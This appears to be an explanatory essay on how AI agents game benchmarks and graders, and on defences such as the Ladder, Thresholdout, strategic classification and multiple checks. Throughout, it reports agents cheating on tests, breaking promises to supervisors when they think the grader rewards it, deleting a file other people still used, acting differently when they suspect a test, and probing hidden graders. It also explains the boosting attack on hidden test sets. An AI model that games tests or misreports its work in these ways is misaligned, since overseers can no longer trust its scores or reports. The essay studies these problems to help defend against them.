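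*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, takes a stricter approach to intent. Its audit counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its purpose is clear from the commands themselves. Attempts that the agent later reversed still count. A model's written reasoning can support a finding but is not required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. The auditors excluded eleven borderline cases, including one in which an agent took its own measurements with an edited copy of a checker, and published them separately so that others could include them.

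Harder tasks also bring out more gaming. In Gui's November 2026 study, for example, the answer could not leak, but nearly every model looked for it. They started with the project's history, and some moved on to more specialised searches, such as sweeping the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Counting only successful cheating would have given every model a rate of zero.

How often o3 cheats depends heavily on the test. CAISI found that it cheated successfully on 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified problems, or 0.4%, while in Thaman's tests its rate was as high as 19.6%. According to Wang and colleagues, the evaluation group METR saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet game more than 30% of runs, and Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some METR tasks where the model could see the scoring function. Comparing cheating rates from different tests is therefore close to meaningless.

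The last source of variation is how thoroughly auditors look for gaming. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. Kouremetis used an AI judge, then a program that searched for patterns the judge had overlooked, then the judge again wherever the two disagreed, and finally a human reviewer. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judges. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge with hidden tests and with a check for edited test files, and found the judge highly effective in clear-cut cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) considers both AI judges and human inspection potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

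### The figures in December 2026

Comparing how often models cheat requires using the same tasks, definition of cheating and audit for all of them. The most recent attempt is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

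| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

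OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The gap between these models and those at the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate.

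The definition is broad enough to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with fooling a grader the way the lookup-table compiler did.

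Gray Swan keeps the test items private and pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, the kind of companies it ranks.

### Whether the problem is fading

Some developers have probably reduced gaming. On Gray Swan's scenarios, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Some Claude models never cheated in Vaid's experiments or in those of Ozer and colleagues, which used quite different tasks. The UK institute believes that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is. If so, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train their models.

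A low rate of gaming is hard to interpret because two kinds of model would produce it. One does the work honestly because its users want that. The other does whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and has inferred that this grader penalises cheating. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards honest work.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish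 only by using a restricted tool, and both had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise less often in the second case, where the leadership preferred completion. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would have broken it more often there. The late version was very honest if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and very dishonest otherwise.

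The researchers saw the same trend in morally neutral choices, such as which of two equivalent code styles to use. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described conflicts only among users, developers and an invented EU law, its preferences changed comparatively little. Capability training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

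A model can act to please a grader more often than its written reasoning shows. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please one in 39% to 42%. OpenAI reports that by the end of capability training, some of the written reasoning was also so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test.

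These results show that capability training can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on who it thinks is grading it, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra seeks reward. The o3 versions were much older and had no safety training, which every major developer now adds, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Apollo Research raises the same doubt about the decline in visible misbehaviour across frontier models, which might reflect better alignment or only better guesses about the grader.

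Kouremetis's result fits both readings too. The strictest instructions forbade cheating, but they also told models that someone was watching and that cheating would gain them nothing. Models would therefore have cheated less whether they wanted to obey or to pass.

A test of gaming produces a score, which can be gamed like any other. Developers know that customers will read Gray Swan's table, so they have a reason to train models to do well on scenarios of that type. Suppose a model recognises 90% of these scenarios as tests and never cheats in them, but cheats 40% of the time when it sees no sign of a test. Its measured rate would be 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's, but it could cheat ten times as often in ordinary work. There is no evidence that any model in the table behaves this way, but the table could not reveal it if one did. Keeping test items private stops developers from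 training on the exact scenarios, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

Tests for reward-seeking have the same weakness. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly in the task, some models suspected a trap. GPT-5.5 took the conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences for a test and wrote the code the user preferred, presumably because it expected that answer to look best. So the researchers instilled beliefs about the grader's preference through training instead. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

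The low rates are therefore good news, but only in a limited way. Someone choosing an agent for work that resembles Gray Swan's scenarios should prefer one that cheats in 1% of them to one that cheats in 60%. Little is known yet about how the best models behave when they expect no grader.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, which had been one of the most widely cited tests of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Buntz puts the share of audited problems with flawed tests at 59.4%, but OpenAI chose which problems to audit, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Deliberate gaming of the kind that CAISI and the Berkeley team looked for was not the main reason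 for the retirement.

Wang and colleagues instead describe the fault as tests that incorrect solutions could pass. Such tests inflate scores, whereas tests that reject correct solutions lower the scores of honest models. For example, an honest model may fail because it didn't use the original programmers' name for a function, even though the task never mentioned that name.

The two problems OpenAI complained about make each other worse. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's problems require a detail that the task doesn't state. A model that has never seen the problems can score at most about 90%, however good it is, but one that remembers the original fixes from its training data can supply the missing details and score 100%. The benchmark still measures coding ability reasonably well for weaker models, but above 90% it measures memory, and by then the developers at the top of the ranking are competing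 over those last few points.

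## Hiding the test and limiting what scores reveal

A model can't remember the answers to a test that nobody has published, so an obvious defence is to keep the test secret. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives two remedies, secrecy and a very simple proxy, but Garrabrant had doubts about both.

People can work out a secret rule from its results. For example, employees whose manager won't explain how they are judged can still see who gets promoted. A simple rule, like choosing the fastest rocket to Mars, leaves out too much of the goal.

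Mathematics comes closest to making a simple rule work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, marks the result. The test therefore doesn't need a hidden answer key or a judge whom a model could flatter. But a mistake in translating a problem into Lean could let a worthless proof pass, and the test becomes less useful as people and AI systems solve the problems. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 as solved and compares the solution dates with the date each model's training data ends, because a later model could recall a published proof. That comparison can't rule out training on unpublished proofs, since a developer could spend months on the problems, keep its proofs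 private, and train its next model on them.

Few tasks have anything like a proof checker, so most scorers who fear gaming hide their tests instead.

### How scores give a hidden test away

Each score reported on a hidden test reveals a little about the answer key. Suppose the test has 10,000 true-or-false questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sets of random answers. About half of the sets score above 50% by luck, and those sets average about 50.4%. The contestant then answers each question with the majority vote of the lucky sets. This final submission scores about 54.5%, although the contestant would score 50% on new questions.

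Blum and Hardt (2015) call this the boosting attack in *The Ladder*. It beats choosing the best of the 400 random sets, which would score about 51.5%. The gap widens with more attempts. With 1,600 sets, the attack would score about 59%, and the best single set only 51.7%.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives general rates for how much a contestant can inflate a score with k submissions on n test items. The possible inflation is of order √(log k / n) if the contestant fixes every submission in advance, and of order √(k/n) if they can use earlier scores to choose later submissions. For n = 10,000 and k = 400, these are about 2% and 20%. The figures leave out constants, which is why the attack above gains 4.5 points rather than 20.

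The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract visual puzzles, ran into this problem when they used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks. With n = 100 and k = 10,000, even the milder formula allows an inflation of 30%, and the other gives no guarantee. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that participants could learn about the hidden tasks from how their scores changed when they altered a submission.

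AI agents can do this much faster than people. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running the model GLM-5.2 wrote a program that submitted predictions to the hidden grader 128 times and kept the settings that scored best.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's last published one. They measure submissions by their loss, here the share of wrong answers. The algorithm works as follows:

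1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and starts with no published loss.
2. For each submission, the organiser calculates the loss on the hidden test.
3. If this is lower than the last published loss by more than the step size, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the last published loss.

A contestant whose submissions have losses of 0.300, 0.296, 0.283 and 0.279 would see 0.30, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28. They couldn't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse.

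This withholds most of the feedback the boosting attack needs. If the first random set in the earlier example has a published loss of 0.50, another must get below 0.49 to register, and about one in 44 would. The next must get below 0.48, and about one in 30,000 would. The contestant therefore learns of one or two lucky sets instead of 200.

The proof counts the possible histories. With a step of 0.01, the published loss can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are, so a contestant can see only a limited number of different sequences of scores. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for submissions fixed in advance to every submission that could follow from any of these sequences. A smaller step gives contestants more precise scores but allows more sequences. At the best step size, the error is of order (log k / n)^(1/3). For 10,000 test items, again without constants, the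 rates compare like this:

| Submissions | Fixed in advance | Using earlier scores, ordinary leaderboard | Using earlier scores, Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| 400 | 2.4% | 20% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 100% | 9.7% |

The Ladder's guarantee therefore helps little in a contest with a few dozen submissions, but it hardly weakens with thousands. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. At n = 10,000, that is a change from 4.6% to 2.5%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than √(log k / n).

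The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far, so contestants get no reliable score for their other submissions. Requiring a fixed minimum improvement can also hide real progress once the leaders are close together. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version in which a submission must instead beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting (tuning to the particular test items) to begin with, so the trial mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't disrupt rankings.

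The Ladder tracks each account separately, so a contestant with several accounts can get more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten teams that share everything they learn pose the same problem as one team with ten accounts, but a rule against multiple accounts would not catch them. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version of the Ladder that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

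In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested an even more restrictive Ladder on AI research agents. After each attempt to build a better model, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, agents with this one bit of feedback did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw exact scores. The agents that saw exact scores didn't overfit either, so the restriction didn't hurt performance but also wasn't needed to prevent overfitting. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself, the examples that produced the scores, and told them to maximise the result whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

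### The reusable hold-out

The Ladder limits how often a contestant learns anything. Thresholdout, a method from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), instead hides the test result whenever the contestant's own estimate is already accurate. It uses a training set that the contestant can see and a hold-out set that they can't.

For each model, Thresholdout compares the average score on the training set with the average score on the hold-out set. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the contestant gets the training score. If they differ by more, the contestant gets the hold-out score with random noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single test item can noticeably change the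 scores it returns.

A model that scores 90% in training and 89.8% on the hold-out set would get back 90%, which reveals almost nothing about the hold-out set. One that scores 90% and 84% would get back a number near 84% and use up part of the budget. Contestants can therefore check exponentially many results in the size of the hold-out set, as long as few of them are overfitted.

However, the proven guarantee requires about 1.7 million hidden items to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, because Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to tight ones, but most AI benchmarks have only hundreds or thousands of items.

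The method also needs adapting to language models, which train on so much of the web that they have no comparable training score. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from anywhere, so a developer could submit its own claim about its model, and the scorer would confirm or correct it. If developers shared one budget, a rival could use it up by submitting false claims, which would end scoring for everyone. Separate budgets would prevent this but reveal more information in total, especially to developers who work together.

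### Why rankings often survived

These bounds describe the worst that contestants could do, but for years developers did much less harm. Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models scored lower on the new sets, but Bertran and colleagues report that most of the improvements from one model to the next carried over. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little serious overfitting.

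Moritz Hardt, who co-invented the Ladder, concludes in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks mainly produce rankings, because scores don't carry over between datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

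Reusing a test set can cause less overfitting than expected for several reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that developers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that competing models tend to make the same predictions, so thousands of submissions may contain only a few that differ much.

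Neither explanation covers a contestant who attacks the test. The ranking can also fail if developers prepared their models for the test differently. The ImageNet contestants used the same training data, but today's developers choose their own, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more of the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

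*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how uneven preparation has become. The researchers let four publicly available models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, recited other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers gave no credit for the recited items.

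The leak is beyond doubt, but the reversal depends on counting every recited item as wrong. On GSM8K, this lowered ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE had recited 80.1% of the questions, so it answered about 86% of the rest correctly. Some of those may have leaked too, since the researchers counted only exact copies. The true ranking could lie anywhere between the original and the adjusted one.

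A correct ranking of models doesn't show whether any of them meets a required standard, such as being trustworthy enough to run a chemical plant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* compares a benchmark used to rank models to a compass, and one used to show that a model meets a standard to a certificate. It warns that the rankings can be wrong too. Benchmarks that combine many tasks are especially prone to this, because adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones.

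### Private and changing tests in 2025 and 2026

After the 10,000 scores, the ARC organisers split their hidden tasks into two sets. Participants see their scores on one set during a contest, and the other set determines the final result. Kaggle does the same, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes its split as a defence against contestants who reconstruct the answers through repeated submissions.

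A developer that cooperates with testing could still keep the tasks, because the organisers must send them to its servers to test a commercial model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore uses 55 "semi-private" game environments for such tests and reserves another 55 for its contest, sharing those with very few partners. Its 25 public environments only demonstrate the format.

Rivals can learn a lot from public examples without seeing the hidden tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers from an earlier version of the ARC test. In its reasoning, the model used ARC's colours for the numbers, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, although nobody had told it that the tasks came from ARC. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a model can overfit to a private test that resembles the public one too closely, but they can't say how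 much this raised scores or whether any developer intended it.

*ARC-AGI-3* makes the hidden environments deliberately unlike the public ones. In an early trial, researchers built support software for three public environments, then tried it on the rest. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0% on another. The official ranking does not allow such software. The drawback of making the hidden test different is that contestants can no longer use the public one to predict how they will do.

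Limiting submissions slows the leak of information about a hidden test but doesn't stop it. A limit of five a day still allows 400 submissions in 80 days. Partners can divide the attempts and pool the results, while rivals can study any scores on a public leaderboard. Developers can also avoid a limit on public entries by testing many variants privately, which Arena permits.

Fresh tasks make old answers less useful, and one way to create them is to change familiar problems slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Here too, the ranking stayed the same. Some of the drop may have come from the altered tasks being harder, not from the models having memorized the originals.

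A developer that helps test a new set of tasks before release could leak it, and rivals can use retired tasks to train for the next set. Replacing tasks also makes it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's. Some benchmarks stay difficult by collecting new items that current models get wrong. But *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

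Another option is to draw the metric at random after the work is finished. Suppose the company tells the coding agent that a coin toss will decide whether it scores correctness or readability. Both then have the same expected reward, so the agent does best by splitting its effort evenly, and the company pays for only one evaluation. This works only if the list of metrics covers what matters and nobody knows the draw in advance. A partner inside the company could reveal the draw. Rivals who watch enough rounds could work out the list and the odds, then ignore anything that never comes up. In a competition, everyone must also face the same draw, or luck will decide the ranking.

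Randomness can also help catch a leak. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) deliberately corrupts some of the answers in a test for AI systems that do scientific research. If 10% of the answers are wrong at random, even a perfect honest model should score only about 90%. A model that scores 97% has almost certainly seen the answer key. However, a model that knows about the corrupted answers could keep its score below the limit, and a partner could tell it what the limit is.

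### Trusting whoever keeps the test

All of these methods depend on whoever holds the hidden test. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong. OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, apart from a hold-out set, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train on the material.

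For 50 further problems, Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a real hold-out, and wanted OpenAI's model tested on problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection is reasonable, because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them or train a model on similar ones. Withholding the solutions makes this slower and more expensive, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had done it. OpenAI's rivals had no such access, so comparisons with their models are harder to trust even if OpenAI never used its advantage.

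According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to a separate set of unsolved problems, and promises everyone the same terms. Equal access removes the advantage of one developer over another, but it lets all of them practise against the grader.

An honest keeper can also make mistakes that nobody else can find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page says that only twelve problems are public. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Anyone who had relied on the earlier scores to measure what models could do had underestimated them. Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, but it would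 have given every developer the test.

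## Checks, audits and rewards that make gaming pay less

A scorer who can't keep a test secret can publish the rule and plan for people to game it. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which a scorer announces a rule for accepting people, who can then pay to change their data. In the paper's example, pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might admit pupils based on the number of books they have at home. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads, and will if the books cost less than a place is worth to them.

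The scorer can allow for gaming by raising the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 70 and people are willing to game their scores up by as much as 10 points to pass. Anyone whose honest score is above 60 will then pass. If the scorer raises the mark to 80, only people with honest scores above 70 will pass, as intended. But someone with an honest score of 75 who refuses to game will now fail.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average amount that people who deserve to pass would have to spend to do so. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, a scorer who adjusts for gaming can't gain accuracy without increasing this burden. If deserving people's scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100, raising the pass mark from 70 to 80 increases the burden from zero to about 1.7 points per person. Raising it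 to 75 increases the burden to only about 0.4 points and still shuts out half of the undeserving people who had been gaming their way in, if their scores are evenly spread too. Milli and colleagues argue for considering such compromises, partly because the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

For the higher mark to work, gaming must also be about equally hard for everyone. Someone with an honest score of 65 who can add 16 points by gaming will still pass at 80, while someone with an honest score of 75 who can add only 3 will fail.

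A scorer can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tried this on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware from a message defeats the message's purpose, so the link is hard to give up. Their rule, which used estimates of this difficulty, detected spam more accurately than a standard method even when the estimates were rough and there was little gaming.

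### Making real work the cheapest way to score

A scorer wants some of the effort that raises a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scorer can encourage that effort without observing it. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, while cheating raises only the test mark and copying raises only the homework mark.

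Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Cheating and copying are each the fastest way to raise one mark, but matching 10 hours of studying on both marks would take 6.7 hours of each, or 13.3 hours in total. If the teacher counts the two marks equally, studying raises the grade fastest. Cheating raises it faster only if the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade.

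If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour instead, 4 hours of each would earn the same marks as 10 hours of studying. The student could use the remaining 2 hours to raise the marks further, so no weighting could make studying the best choice.

No rule that rewards higher marks, however complicated, can make the desired effort the best choice if some mix of other actions does at least as well on every measure for less total effort. If no such mix exists, some weighted sum of the measures will make the desired effort the best choice.

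Adding a measure therefore helps if real work raises it and the known tricks don't. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* similarly recommends using several different metrics and considering how people might exploit them before adopting them. But the scorer must know how much each action raises each measure, which is difficult. When the coding agent replaced its compiler with a lookup table, the visible tests suddenly became very easy to pass.

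Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study a harder case, in which there is only one measure and gaming it is cheaper than improving. In a single test, everyone would game. A series of tests can change this, because skill lasts from one test to the next and gaming has to be repeated. Improvement can be worthwhile only if

(1 − β × γ) × cost of improving by one point < cost of gaming one point,

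where β is how much people value the next round's reward compared with this round's, and γ is the share of their skill that they keep. If improving costs 10, gaming costs 4, and β and γ are both 0.9, the left side is 1.9, so the scorer has a chance. If people keep only half their skill, it is 5.5, and no series of tests can make them improve.

The scorer must also set the difficulty of each test well. Huang and colleagues find that people may game a test that is too easy as well as one that is too hard. They design a series of tests in which people advance entirely through honest effort, helped by the better learning opportunities that come with each promotion. However, they assume gaming earns points for one round only. An AI agent can keep exploiting a flaw in a grader until somebody fixes it, which would remove much of the advantage that lasting skill has over gaming.

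### How much several checks can catch

If gaming is too cheap for any scoring rule to discourage, a scorer has to look for it directly. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers an AI agent that reports success on its tasks and may do so falsely. If check k catches a false report with probability sₖ, Su's bound is

share of gaming ≤ (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K),

which is the product of the K checks' miss rates. Three independent checks that each catch half of the false reports leave at most 12.5%. If all three fail on the same cases, they leave 50%, no better than one check.

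If a successful fake earns 1 point, a caught one earns nothing, and each check misses half of all fakes, three independent checks cut the expected reward for faking to 0.125 points. A trick is no longer worth trying if the effort outweighs that reward. If all three checks miss the same fakes, the expected reward is still 0.5 points.

The bound also assumes that a caught report never benefits the agent and that agents don't adapt to the checks, though Su acknowledges that they may. An agent that learns where the checks are weak can choose those cases, so the miss rate it faces may be much higher than average.

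A scorer could also misread the 12.5%. Su defines gaming as a share of all reports agents make, not of those the scorer accepts. Suppose agents report 100 successes and 80 are false. Three independent checks would let 10 false reports through along with the 20 true ones, so a third of the accepted reports would be false.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest work, three independent checks will flag about 14% of it. A scorer who rejects everything flagged therefore penalizes some honest parties along with those gaming the score.

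### AI graders that favour their own kind

Scorers increasingly use AI models as checks, and these models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By a standard formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.

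Judges are even less independent when they mark their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names of the models hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 2.94 places.

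Comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer separates favouritism from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was about one place, because the other judges also ranked it first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, yet it was still slightly biased in its own favour, because the other judges placed its answers even lower.

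Simple precautions made little difference. Removing the grading criteria left the average bias at 1.26 places, and revealing each answer's author to the judges reduced it by only 0.09. Ansari and colleagues think judges respond to features such as style and formatting. The team had not yet completed a review by physicians, so the results don't show which judges were right.

Models favour answers from other models by the same developer, so forbidding them to judge their own answers doesn't remove all favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open-weight models, and no model judged its own output. Answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in the same family as the model that wrote them than from other judges. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the head-to-head results.

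Familiarity may explain much of this effect. The judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity is the cause.

The bias may not be universal. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also studied older models, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues found a bias in Llama, but it was the smallest of the four. The two studies used different model versions and methods, so a scorer would need to test the judges on its own panel.

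These experiments measured preferences, not how often judges miss gaming. But if several judges trust the same familiar style, a faked answer in that style could get past all of them. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, recommends combining checks that look at different evidence, such as an agent's reasoning, its code changes and its results on tests it has never seen. Such checks are more likely to make independent errors than an additional judge that reads the same answer.

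### What to do after finding gaming

Hochberg compares several responses in a model of an AI agent in training. A simplified version uses a task that honest work can't solve. Faking a solution earns a reward of 1 and costs 0.05, and a check catches 80% of fakes. The agent's expected gains are:

| Response | Faking a solution | Stopping and reporting the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0 |
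| Withdraw the reward when the check catches a fake | 0.15 | 0 |
| Also impose a penalty equal to the reward | −0.65 | 0 |
| Repair the flaw so that fakes never pay | −0.05 | 0 |
| Withdraw the reward from caught fakes and pay 0.3 for a truthful report | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Withdrawing the reward when a fake is caught removes most of the gain from faking, but faking is still the best choice. Adding a penalty makes faking a worse choice than honest work in this example, but it also increases the harm to honest agents when the check is wrong. If the check wrongly flags 5% of honest successes, an honest agent loses an average of 0.05 in withdrawn rewards and another 0.05 in penalties. Penalties may also encourage gaming that is harder to detect.

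Repairing the flaw works even when the check would have missed the fake. It is the best response when the scorer knows what to repair, but other flaws may remain. In Hochberg's model, attempts to exploit a repaired flaw also fade slowly when the agent loses almost nothing by trying.

Rewarding an agent for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible gives it a better option than faking, provided the reward exceeds the expected gain from faking. If the check caught only 40% of fakes, the expected gain from faking would be 0.55, and a reward of 0.3 would be too small.

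The agent might also avoid work by falsely reporting that a hard task is impossible. Suppose the effort of honest work takes 0.8 off the reward, leaving a gain of 0.2, while a false report gains 0.3. If the scorer investigates half of all reports and gives no reward for those it finds false, a false report gains only 0.15 on average, and honest work is the best choice again. The harder the honest work, the more reports the scorer has to investigate. Investigating can take a lot of work, because proving that a task is solvable may require solving it.

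Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part when OpenAI's agents gamed a test together in July 2026. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to Hochberg, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI has responded by expanding its graders to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

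Hochberg's simulations suggest that rewards for reporting problems should come before any penalty. When both began together, agents in some versions had still not learned to report problems by the end of training. Nobody has yet tested the simulations' predictions by training real language models.

NIST counts a solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model may not have understood that intent. This is enough reason to cancel the score, because the score no longer measures the ability being tested, but a penalty is harder to justify, especially if the rules were unclear.

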